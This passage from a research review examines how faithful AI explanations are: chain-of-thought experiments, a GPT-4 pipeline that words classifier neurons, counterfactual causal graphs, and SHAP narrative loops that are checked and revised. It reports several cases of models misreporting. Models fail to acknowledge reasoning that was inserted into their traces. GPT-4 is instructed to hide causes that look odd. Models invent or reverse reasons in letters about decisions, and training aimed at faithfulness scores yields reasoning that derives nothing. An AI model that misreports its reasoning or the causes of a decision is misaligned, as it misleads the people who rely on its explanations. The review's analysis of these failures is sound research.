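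The method requires fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, as well as prompting. Every model that used a sequence had been trained on examples of correct sequences, answers and explanations, and without that training it would have had no way to interpret a sequence such as 1,0,0,0,1. But fine-tuning alone did not make explanations consistently match answers. On the random tree, models trained to answer and explain without a sequence wrote explanations with at least 97.5% accuracy, but these agreed with the answers only about half the time.

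Cahlik and colleagues did not test the sequence without training. The closest condition they tested put solved examples in the prompt, but it had no reasoning sequence and used models already trained on similar tasks. An ordinary model could write its intermediate decisions in plain words, then answer and explain in two independent requests, but it is unknown whether this would produce the same agreement.

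### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

With any of these methods, the model might have given the same answer without its written steps. Recent experiments show that the steps sometimes determine the answer and sometimes don't.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into models' reasoning as though the models had written them. For a question about the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the inserted sentence ruled out Einstein because he is human and the writer hates humans. Across 50 such questions, the expected name normally appeared in over 99% of lists, but after the insertion it appeared in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and 8% of those from two Qwen3 models. When the researchers then asked why the name was missing, only 1% to 18% of the models' replies mentioned the inserted reason. Here the reasoning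 was a much better guide to the answer than an explanation requested later.

A list of great scientists has no single correct answer, so little in the question counteracts the inserted text. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used questions with correct answers. They introduced an error into one step of successful reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so the written steps affected its answers more on the tasks where it was less accurate.

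The errors in the mathematics problems were numerical and the others were verbal, and this difference could have skewed the comparison. Jia and Mu therefore also inserted numerical errors into a harder arithmetic task, and 64.5% of these led to wrong answers. The difficulty of the task evidently mattered far more than the type of error. Their three models are small and fairly old, but the result suggests that a model's reasoning explains its answers least when the questions are easy for it.

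An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, though. The model may have ignored the error, or it may have noticed and corrected it, which would show that it was using the text. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases with a classifier model, but the split varied enormously with the instructions they gave it. The same problem affects the 2023 figures. In step-by-step reasoning, the model rewrites its later steps while it can see the original question, so it may repair the mistake. When it answers a sub-question in a separate context, it has much less to check the mistake against. Some of the gap between 9.6% and 33.6% may reflect fewer repairs rather than more faithful reasoning.

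Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three newer open models after each sentence and had them answer immediately. They kept only cases where the reasoning had greatly changed the model's confidence in its answer. A single sentence often took the model from no settled answer to its final one. Gemma 4 typically reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Later sentences often included doubts or rechecks of the result, but the answer stayed the same.

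The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the turning point, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. So the answer depended on the early reasoning, and a reader who took the later doubts as part of the explanation would be misled. The pattern may not hold for every task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that late steps were mostly padding on questions with simple answers, but concluded that they could still contain real computation on harder ones.

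Training models to pass these tests can make their reasoning less informative. In *CRoS* (2026), researchers rewarded models when truncating their reasoning affected the answer. The reasoning averaged only 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 1,890 when the reward was for correct answers, and 41% of its steps were informative, compared with 52%. The models scored well with texts that often failed to derive the answer.

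Users also can't judge whether the reasoning is faithful by whether the answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across its models and datasets.

### What readers make of reasoning texts

Even reasoning that determines the answer explains it only if readers can see how the steps fit together. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote while solving school mathematics problems. The researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model regenerate a chosen later sentence. If the new sentence differed in meaning, the original had depended on the removed one.

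They then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw how the model had continued without that earlier sentence.

One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model instead began to consider what to find first. Another obvious choice is the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Removing that sentence made no difference, probably because the model could still read the distance in the problem itself.

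Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48%. People with a technical background or experience with reasoning texts did no better, and neither did those who spent longer on a question. In half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%). DeepSeek-R1's texts were easier to interpret (38% correct) than Qwen3-32B's (21%).

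The test requires more than following an argument. A person who picks the restatement has understood where the 60 metres came from, and removing one sentence can't reveal a dependence on information that also appears elsewhere. Levy and colleagues also measured effects on the next sentence, not on the final answer. Their results show that a fluent text about an easy problem can leave educated readers with the same mistaken idea of how the model produced it, but not that people misunderstand the mathematics. Measures of readability would not detect that mistaken idea.

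Answering sub-questions in separate contexts might make it easier to see what each answer was based on. When a fresh prompt asks who LeBron James's wife is, a reader can see that the question contains the previous answer, LeBron James, and that the model had nothing else from the original problem to work from. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not show these sub-questions and answers to readers, so this advantage remains untested.

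## Measuring the causes before a language model words them

A language model that receives only a text and its label has to guess what caused the label, as it did with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' latent features. Researchers can instead measure the causes first and then have the language model describe them. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, did this for a program that labels photographs.

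### From a photograph to a list of neurons

The classifier is ResNet18, a small neural network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. It passes an image through layers of pattern detectors, called neurons. Each neuron produces an activation map, which shows how strongly it responds to each part of the image. In one example, the classifier labels a photograph "lakeside".

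First, a program uses Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) to find the ten neurons that contributed most to the label. LRP starts from the classifier's score for "lakeside" and works backwards through the layers, splitting each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron's share is 8 and two earlier neurons contributed 3 and 1 to its input, they receive 6 and 2.

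MILAN, an image-to-text model, then names each of the ten neurons. It finds the training images that activate a neuron most and writes a short phrase for the pattern they show, such as "grass". Next, a program divides each activation map into a grid of nine cells and keeps the cells where the activation exceeds half of its maximum. The pipeline stores the label, names and positions in a fixed format, which the researchers call a meaning representation. For the lakeside photograph, it contains these neurons:

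| Name from MILAN | Where the neuron was active | In the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Left, right, bottom | Yes |
| The ocean | Left, right, bottom | Yes |
| Grass | Left, bottom and both bottom corners | Yes |
| The color green | Right and both right-hand corners | Yes |
| The sky | Top-right corner, bottom-left corner, bottom | No |
| Red white colored objects | Left, right, bottom | No |
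| The color red | Left, right, bottom | No |
| White backgrounds | Left, bottom | No |
| Dogs and guinea pig | Centre | No |
| Animal heads | None given | No |

In the last step, GPT-4 turns this structured description into a paragraph. The researchers wrote the lakeside text themselves as an example for GPT-4 to imitate. That text attributes the label to nature, the ocean, grass and the colour green, and gives their positions. GPT-4 is the only general-purpose language model in the pipeline, and it answers a single prompt.

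### Causes left out because they look wrong

Omitting six of the ten neurons makes the text easier to read, and Miller found that people rarely want every cause. But the prompt requires GPT-4 to leave out neurons whose names don't fit the label, such as "animal heads" for the label "dentist", and never to mention the omission. This instruction appears in the paper's appendix, while the main text describes the prompt's requirements as fluency, a summary, readability and natural wording of positions.

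Suppose the classifier had learned to label photographs "lakeside" partly based on dogs, because many of its training photographs of lakes also showed them. The neuron named "dogs and guinea pig" could then be a real cause, and the explanation would omit it. A filter based on what seems sensible removes the odd causes that a language model would be unlikely to guess. An odd name may also be MILAN's mistake, and then the filter prevents an error. But GPT-4 receives only the names and positions, which aren't enough to distinguish a strange cause from a wrong name. Listing the omitted neurons in a note below the paragraph would keep the text short without hiding them.

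GPT-4 can also make an odd cause sound sensible. According to one explanation, the classifier chose "volcano" partly because it found "a gusher of water, which could be interpreted as lava". No step in the pipeline measured whether the classifier treats water and lava alike.

To check the wording step, the researchers had annotators compare GPT-4's texts with the structured descriptions. The annotators judged 58% of the texts acceptable overall, but found that 8% added information that wasn't in the description and 44% omitted something important. When Llama 3 70B wrote the texts from the same descriptions, 46% added information and 64% had important omissions, yet the annotators again judged 58% acceptable. The overall rating alone would therefore not have shown that Llama's texts added information nearly six times as often.

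### Covering the image and switching off neurons

The researchers compared the pipeline with two older systems. Show, Attend and Tell, which writes captions, described the volcano as "A view of a mountain range in a cloudy sky." NLX-GPT, which answers questions about images and justifies its answers, wrote that there is a mountain in the image "because there is a large mountain in the background". Ten people, five of whom had published on explainable AI, rated the texts from 1 to 5. In separate tests, annotators used the texts to decide which parts of an image to cover or which neurons to switch off.

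| Measure | Show, Attend and Tell | NLX-GPT | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 2.08 | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| Gives insight into the decision | 1.94 | 2.21 | 3.17 |
| Easy to understand | 4.32 | 3.65 | 3.71 |
| Fluent | 4.17 | 3.46 | 4.17 |
| Overall quality | 2.03 | 2.21 | 3.00 |
| Label changed after covering the parts named | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Label changed when only the parts named stayed visible (lower is better) | 80% | 84% | 66% |
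| Label changed after switching off chosen neurons | 20% | 19% | 66% |

The pipeline's texts were the most convincing, but people found the captions easier to understand, probably because they are much shorter. The experts rated the pipeline's overall quality at 3.46, but the non-experts, who are closer to the intended readers, rated it at only 2.54.

In the covering test, annotators drew white rectangles over the parts of the image that an explanation gave as reasons, up to half of the image. In the opposite test, they covered everything else. Both tests favour explanations that point to more of the image, because the label is more likely to change when a larger area is covered and less likely to change when a larger area stays visible. The pipeline's texts are long and mention regions as large as "the lower half", so some of its lead may come from area alone. The researchers don't report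 how much of the image people covered for each method. Covering random places with rectangles of the same size would have been a useful control.

For the neuron test, annotators read an explanation and picked up to five neurons from a list of MILAN's names for them. The researchers then switched those neurons off and ran the classifier again. This tests causes directly, and the gap between 66% and 20% is large. The abstract's claim that such interventions are three times more effective with the pipeline is based on this gap. But the pipeline's texts are built from MILAN's names, so they are easy to match to the list, while an annotator with only a caption has to guess which neurons go with "a cloudy sky".

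The neuron test also can't detect a wrong name. Suppose MILAN names a neuron "grass" although it responds to fences. GPT-4 writes "grass", the annotator picks "grass" from the list, and switching off the neuron changes the label. The explanation passes, but its reader wrongly believes that the classifier relied on grass. The test shows that LRP found influential neurons and that GPT-4 passed on enough of their names, but not that the explanation is faithful.

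### Whether the neurons' names are correct

Wojciechowski and colleagues argue that naming neurons with a captioning step doesn't harm faithfulness as long as the names are good enough, but other researchers have found reasons to doubt that they are. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports that MILAN's names are sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), crowd workers gave MILAN's names for neurons in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 an average rating below 3.3, compared with over 4.1 for the paper's own method. Both papers present methods that compete with MILAN, but they agree that its names are weak.

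Ratings like these may not show whether a neuron's name is right. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out that people usually judge a name by the few images that activate the neuron most, which may not represent its general behavior. They propose testing a name by having a text-to-image model generate pictures of what it describes. If the name is right, the neuron should respond more strongly to these pictures than to ordinary control images.

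*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar test into the naming process. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the images that activated it most suggested two names, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the first activated the neuron 26% of the time and pictures of the second 98%, so the method kept only the second name. Across neurons in the larger ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 46% for MILAN's names and 86% for the verified ones. The 86% is partly due to selection, because the method discards names that fail this same test and skips neurons without a clear function. Even so, 46% is low for names that an explanation presents as what the classifier detected.

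Other recent work also tests a language model's proposals against the classifier. In Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues' *LINE* (2026), a language model suggests a name for a neuron, a text-to-image model generates an image from that name, and the neuron's response to the image guides the next suggestion. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), Akash, Bhusal and colleagues have a language model propose concepts for each class, then use the classifier's internal features to determine which to keep. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) scores a description by moving the classifier's internal representation slightly in the direction the text describes and measuring how much the class score changes. A description that fits the image but has no effect on the label would get no credit.

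### Better evidence or better prompting

The pipeline probably improved on the baselines because it used measurements from inside the classifier, which neither baseline had. GPT-4 words the explanation from a single prompt containing all the evidence, so splitting the request can't explain the improvement.

Wojciechowski and colleagues didn't test what a capable language model could write from only the photograph and the label. They could also have shown readers the structured description without GPT-4's paragraph, to find out whether the wording step made the explanation clearer. A third useful control would be to give GPT-4 the names of ten randomly chosen neurons. It might still find a few that fit a lake and write a persuasive paragraph, particularly since it is prompted to drop names that don't fit.

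### Changing one concept in a text

LRP needs access to a model's neurons, which users of a commercial language model normally don't have. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead change texts and record how the model labels the new versions. They produce a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The graph describes how the model labels a whole set of texts, whereas the lakeside explanation concerns a single photograph.

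Their worked example is an invented task in which a language model reads "Today I ate a bright orange, mushy papaya" and labels the fruit "tasty" or "not tasty".

| Step | Done by | Result for the papaya |
|---|---|---|
| Label the text | Language model | "Not tasty", which replaces the dataset's own label of "tasty" |
| Propose concepts that separate the labels | Language model | Softness, colour and origin |
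| State which labels each concept supports | Language model | Softness supports "not tasty", and colour supports "tasty" |
| Filter the concepts | Program | Drops origin, because most texts don't mention it |
| Change one concept | Language model | "Today I ate a bright orange, firm papaya." |
| State again which labels each concept supports | Language model | Softness now supports "tasty", and colour is unchanged |
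| Accept or reject the new text | Program | Accepts it |
| Draw the graph | Statistical program | Arrows among softness, colour and the label |

The model being explained also does all the steps marked as done by a language model. Replacing the dataset's label with the model's answer is essential, because the graph should explain that answer even when it is wrong.

The papaya text then starts a chain. In each of 11 rounds, the model tries to edit the last accepted version to change each concept in turn. If a new text fails the check, the model gets feedback and up to five more tries. With two concepts, one original text can produce up to 22 new ones. The chains are meant to supply combinations that are rare in the original data, such as a firm papaya of an unappetising colour. They are loosely based on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a large space of possibilities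 through a sequence of small random steps.

The model also labels the accepted texts, and a statistical program called σ-CG searches all the results for patterns of dependence. An arrow from softness to the label would mean that softness still helps predict the label once the other concepts are known. The paper does not show the final arrows for the papaya.

### The three tasks

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied the method to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. In the first task, the models read 1,448 synthetic patient descriptions and diagnosed migraine, sinusitis or influenza. In the second, they labelled 2,096 IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. In the third, they read 395 items from Reddit, each with a question and two answers, and chose the better answer. Because what makes an answer good depends on the question, the researchers drew a separate graph for each question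 they analysed: 48 for Gemini, 18 for Qwen and 10 for gpt-oss.

For the diagnoses, all three models settled on fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and two of them added fatigue. The researchers count this as a success because these symptoms match the variables that generated the synthetic patients. However, the prompt that asks for symptoms contains three toy patients whose descriptions mention all five, so the models may have taken the symptoms from the prompt rather than from the data.

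The models produced different lists for film reviews. Gpt-oss listed recommendation, enjoyment, tone, audience engagement and overall quality. Several of these nearly restate the label. For example, saying that a review is positive because it recommends the film doesn't show which words the model treated as a recommendation.

### Where the graph can go wrong

The check on each edited text tolerates one or two unintended changes. Some tolerance is reasonable, because concepts often change together in real texts. But Gemini's list for the diagnoses has only four symptoms, so with a tolerance of two, an edit could change three of them and still pass. With a tolerance of one, the papaya edit would have passed even if the colour had changed too.

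The prompt for editing patient descriptions contains an example of this problem. The model has to add a headache to a description that mentions only fatigue and nausea, and the sample answer adds a throbbing headache "that worsens with light exposure". Light sensitivity is on all three models' lists of symptoms. If the diagnosis then changed to migraine, either the headache or the light sensitivity could have caused the change.

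The program accepts or rejects an edit based only on the language model's description of what changed, so it cannot detect the added light sensitivity if that description omits it. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may spread through the later steps, and they suggest human audits or checks by several models.

A cause that isn't on the list can't appear in the graph, because the method assumes that the text affects the label only through the listed concepts. In the Reddit task, for example, swapping the order of the two answers changed the models' choice in over 30% of cases. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to balance out this effect, which is sensible for studying the other causes. But the resulting graphs contain concepts such as clarity and relevance, and don't show that an answer's position often decided the outcome.

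It is also uncertain whether the model uses the listed concepts when it labels a text. The diagnosis prompt includes no instruction to base the answer on them. The graph relies on the model's answers to a separate prompt about which diseases each symptom fits. The model could judge symptoms differently when asked about them directly than when making a diagnosis.

### How well the graph predicts the labels

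No one knows the true graph of a language model's decisions, so the researchers tested whether their graphs predict its labels. They trained a simple statistical model to predict the label from its direct causes in the graph, the concepts with arrows pointing directly to it. They did the same with every set of concepts that lacked at least one direct cause. Each cell gives the accuracy with the direct causes, followed by the average accuracy with the other sets.

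| Language model | Diagnoses | Film reviews | Choice of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 67%, 61% | 80%, 77% | 79%, 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67%, 59% | 84%, 78% | 83%, 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63%, 56% | 80%, 75% | 64%, 62% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The graph's direct causes did better in all nine settings, by 2 to 8 points. That lead is hard to interpret because the other sets include single concepts. If four of five concepts have arrows to the label, those four will usually contain more information than an average alternative set. Comparing sets of the same size would have been fairer. For Qwen's diagnoses, the graph's set was among the three best in only half of the test runs.

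The concept values also make prediction easier than it sounds, because each value indicates which labels a concept supports. If the values for a patient's fever, fatigue and facial pressure all point to influenza, predicting that the model will diagnose influenza doesn't require much insight into its reasoning, so 63% to 67% on the diagnoses is modest.

In the paper's ablation of the counterfactuals, predictions on the diagnoses and film reviews were most accurate on average when the training data included the edited texts. But the researchers had expanded the test set by the same method, so the edited training texts probably resembled the test texts more than the originals did. The result supports generating more varied evidence, though the same result on texts from another source would support it better.

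Each accepted edit gives a text before and after a change, along with the model's label for both. Counting how often the label changed when only softness had changed would be a simpler, direct way to estimate the effect of softness, and most readers would understand the result without learning to read a causal graph. The patient descriptions come from *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for scoring explanations like these against counterfactuals. *LIBERTy* notes that on an earlier benchmark, many popular methods often estimated the effects of concepts no better than a naive baseline. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues used only the descriptions and did not score their graphs against counterfactuals.

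### What the graph costs, and the missing single prompt

Running the concept and counterfactual steps with Gemini cost about $540, mostly because the chains need many requests. The researchers estimate the equivalent computing cost for the two open models at under $5. Once the edited texts exist, an ordinary processor can produce the graphs within minutes.

This method has no wording step, so it avoids the problem of GPT-4 omitting awkward causes. But its output is a diagram of concepts and arrows, and no one tested whether people could understand or use it. Another prompt could put the diagram into words, but that would bring back the risks of omission and invention that Wojciechowski and colleagues measured.

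Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also did not compare their graph with the answer to a single prompt. They could have given each model the same labelled texts and list of concepts, asked which concepts directly affected its labels, and scored the answer as they scored the graph. Adding the edited texts and their labels to that prompt would separate the value of the new evidence from that of the statistical step. If the prompt's answer had predicted the labels equally well, building the graph would have added work without improving the predictions.

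## Checking a narrative against feature attributions and revising it

A language model can misreport causes even when a program has measured them and put them in the prompt. GPT-4 did this with lists of neurons, and other models do it with SHAP tables, which are shorter and simpler. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) counted such errors in letters that five language models wrote from a single prompt. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) used a program to find the errors so that the language model could correct them.

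### What a single prompt gets wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues trained a classifier on each of four public datasets, covering loan applicants, employees, secondary-school students and law-school applicants. For each dataset, they took 100 unfavourable decisions, such as a refused loan or compulsory remedial classes. The prompt contained the person's details, the predicted risk, the three features with the largest SHAP values, and instructions for explaining the decision to that person.

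To check a letter, another language model lists the features it mentions, with the importance, direction and value it gives for each. A program then compares the list with the SHAP table and the person's record. The method and its three scores come from Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*. Rank accuracy is the share of features in the right place in the order of importance. Sign accuracy is the share whose effect on the prediction has the right direction. Value accuracy is the share whose stated value matches the record. All three use the same formula:

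accuracy = correct entries ÷ entries that the text contains

Value accuracy covers only the features whose values the letter gives. A letter that wrongly ranks Ruth's debt above her income has both features in the wrong place, so that one swap counts as two errors in rank accuracy.

| Language model | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
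| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 80.5% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 72.8% | 76.2% | 92.9% |

All five models copied most values correctly, but the two small ones got the direction of the effect wrong for about one feature in four. In 86% of all direction errors, the letter listed a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a plausible falsehood, because it sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP table. The small models made this error with more than half of all favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%.

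### Expected causes and invented ones

Some of these errors occur because a language model relies on its prior associations with a feature instead of the table. In the employment data, one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving for every employee who had it. GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 letters, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. In the credit data, having no checking account, no known savings or a credit history labelled "critical" counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these three effects correctly, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

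Such errors affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men, because more women than men in the employment data had one to five years of experience. The feature values themselves seem to be the cause, since younger employees had the same problem and relabelling them as older in the prompt made almost no difference.

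Language models also invent reasons when the table offers none for an unfavourable decision. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, all three features in the table pointed towards passing. This could happen because the researchers set the threshold very low, at a 10% predicted risk of failing. An honest letter would have told these students that their strongest features favoured them but that their risk was still above the threshold. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B instead described strengths as weaknesses, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts, telling employees with outside job offers that they had received few.

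Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had already seen language models' expectations override the evidence. They gave four models tables in which they had reversed the order and signs of the features. Between 15% and 31% of the signs in the resulting narratives matched the original tables, depending on the model. Only about 4% would have matched if the models had reported the falsified tables as faithfully as genuine ones. In the student data, the models most often restored the sign of past class failures, which the falsified tables had presented as helping a student to pass.

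In that experiment, the models' "corrections" brought the text closer to the truth because the researchers had falsified the tables. With a genuine table, the same kind of correction would hide a real oddity in the classifier. Leaving out badly fitting neurons had a similar effect, although the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to do that.

A more detailed single prompt prevents many errors. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared a short prompt with a longer one that told the model to make each feature's rank and direction clear. Averaged over the four models, the longer prompt raised rank accuracy from 73% to 88% and sign accuracy from 87% to 98%. Some of the gain may come from clearer wording, since the extracting model can misread an ambiguous sentence. People make these mistakes too, as narratives the research team wrote by hand scored about 95% for rank and 97% for sign.

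### Explingo, a writer with a grader

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) used one GPT-4o model to write narratives from SHAP values and another to grade the narratives. In MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, Zytek says that a language model often avoids a mistake when checking a task even if it makes that mistake when doing it.

The grader checks whether a narrative is accurate and rates how complete it is and how closely its style matches user-written examples. A program scores conciseness from the number of words per feature. The table shows average scores out of 4 for different numbers of examples in the writer's prompt.

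| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| 1 written by hand | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| 5 written by hand | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| 1 written by hand, 3 approved by the grader | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

Examples made the narratives shorter and closer to the desired style but lowered their scores for accuracy and completeness. Zytek told MIT News that the more style guidelines the team added, the more likely the model was to introduce errors.

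Some of the lost accuracy may come from grading errors. In one set of narratives about computer files, all scored zero for accuracy, possibly because they used words like "larger" and the grader had no information about the size of a typical file. The grader also failed a correct sentence about a poisonous mushroom. It had agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 test cases, but the researchers had used the same cases to improve its prompt, so agreement would probably be lower on new material. The bottom row has a further problem, because the grader that scored the narratives had also chosen three of the examples used as models for them.

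Explingo can hide a narrative that scores too low and show the user the ordinary chart instead. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives the model that wrote the narrative no feedback about what was wrong.

### One student's narrative

In He and Martens's system, a language model called the narrator receives a SHAP table with the four most important features and writes up to ten sentences. An evaluator uses a language model to extract each feature's rank, sign and value from the text, and a program compares them with the table. The narrator then receives the errors and revises its text, with the table still in its prompt, and the evaluator checks the revision.

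One of their narratives explains a prediction about whether a student will pass an exam. It contains all three kinds of error.

| Error in the narrative | Evaluator's report | What a critic adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 5 instead of 4 for how often the student goes out | Going out has an error in its value | The correct number |
| Presents weekend drinking as raising the chance of passing | Weekend drinking has an error in its sign | An instruction to reverse the direction |
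| Swaps the importance of going out and past failures | Both have errors in their rank | Instructions for moving the sentences |

The critic in the last column is optional. A program can write the critic's instructions from fixed rules because it already has the correct table. In another version, a language model condenses those instructions to make them less repetitive. The coherence agent, also optional, is a language model that suggests ways to make the text flow better.

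He and Martens changed the accuracy formula to count an unstated value as correct:

accuracy = (correct entries + unstated entries) ÷ all features

Suppose a narrative about four features gives two numbers, one of them wrong, and describes the other two values as "many" and "often". Its value accuracy is 50% under the original formula but 75% under the new one. If it gave no numbers, it would score 100%. The narrator could therefore raise its score by replacing a wrong number with a vague word, even though this tells the reader less. This probably had little effect on the results below, because value accuracy was already 99% before any revision. It would matter more where people need exact figures.

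### Fewer errors after two revisions

The main experiment used 100 narratives, 20 from each of five datasets about students, football matches, credit, diabetes and strokes. DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote them, and to leave room for improvement, He and Martens used the worst of its four runs. Five other language models then revised these narratives. Each system used one model for all its language-model tasks, so Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, checked its own revisions.

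With Claude as evaluator, 30 of the 100 initial narratives had at least one error, although rank, sign and value accuracy were all above 90%. After two revisions, 3 narratives were still unfaithful with the plain error reports, 9 with the language-model critic and 8 with the rule-based critic. The abstract calls the best result a 90% reduction after three rounds, counting the check of the original text as the first round.

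The plain reports did best, which is surprising because they contain no corrections. Claude could find the right answer in the SHAP table, and a vague report left it free to decide what to change. In one narrative about a football match, it added phrases such as "second most impactful" where the text had described several effects only as slight or minor. These phrases made the ranking easier for the evaluator to extract and probably easier for a reader to follow. The critics' version kept the ambiguous wording, and the evaluator wrongly reported an error.

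In another narrative, the features were in the right order, but the phrase "most critically" overstated the importance of the least important one. The critic told Claude to move sentences that were already in the right place, and the language-model version of the critic also told it to change nothing else. Claude left the text unchanged.

He and Martens read the failures by hand and judged the three designs comparable for Claude, because several of the remaining errors were the evaluator's mistakes. The designs differ more for the other models. Each cell below gives the number of unfaithful narratives after two revisions, with a voting variant's result in brackets.

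| Feedback | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error reports | 3 (1) | 21 (7) | 6 (4) | 23 (15) | 14 (15) |
| Language-model critic | 9 (6) | 8 (3) | 9 (7) | 13 (7) | 5 (9) |
| Rule-based critic | 8 (6) | 5 (8) | 10 (8) | 12 (8) | 7 (7) |
| Language-model critic and coherence agent | 28 (23) | 47 (40) | 25 (17) | 28 (26) | 21 (23) |
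| Rule-based critic and coherence agent | 25 (20) | 41 (39) | 24 (14) | 35 (27) | 24 (32) |

Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek did better with exact instructions. DeepSeek left 14 narratives unfaithful when given plain reports, and the researchers attributed 10 of these to unclear feedback. The two kinds of critic performed about equally well, with 44 and 42 failures across the five models, so using a language model to reword the program's instructions did not help.

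The loop also corrected many errors that came from the model's expectations. In one SHAP table, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the original narrative said the opposite. He and Martens report that the designs without a coherence agent largely resolved such cases with Claude, though one remained with DeepSeek. A model seems less likely to override a specific report that a sign is wrong than a number in a table.

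### Voting, longer loops and longer narratives

In the voting variant, all five language models extract the ranks, signs and values, and the majority decides. Voting reduced the number of failures in most combinations but often increased it for DeepSeek. With Claude as the narrator, voting still led to wrong extractions in 18 cases, and in 13 of those the other models had outvoted a correct extraction by DeepSeek. The results with and without voting are hard to compare directly because the vote determines both the feedback and the final score, so some of the improvement may come from more accurate scoring rather than better narratives.

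When the loop ran for up to ten rounds with the rule-based critic, revisions after the second helped little, except with Llama. At the end, 27 narratives across the five models still failed the check. The researchers read them and concluded that the evaluator was wrong about 23 and that the critic's confusing instructions caused the other four failures.

Narratives with eight features were harder. Rank accuracy rose with all five models but finished between 80% and 97%, compared with 93% to 98% for four features. All five models started by evaluating the same 100 texts, yet the starting rank accuracy was 66% when measured with Llama's extractions and 78% with DeepSeek's. That difference comes entirely from the evaluators.

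### A comparison with a single prompt

The reduction from 30 to 3 looks more impressive than it is because it starts from the worst of four runs, and a fresh draft without any feedback would probably have contained fewer errors too. To avoid this problem, a further experiment had each language model write its own first draft from a single prompt, then revise it with the rule-based critic. The table shows accuracy before and after two revisions.

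| Language model | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5% → 97.0% | 98.3% → 99.5% | 97.8% → 99.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 77.0% → 92.5% | 92.8% → 97.8% | 98.3% → 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% → 95.3% | 98.0% → 100% | 98.8% → 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3% → 89.8% | 92.0% → 98.5% | 99.3% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 98.0% → 100% | 96.8% → 99.8% | 99.0% → 100% |

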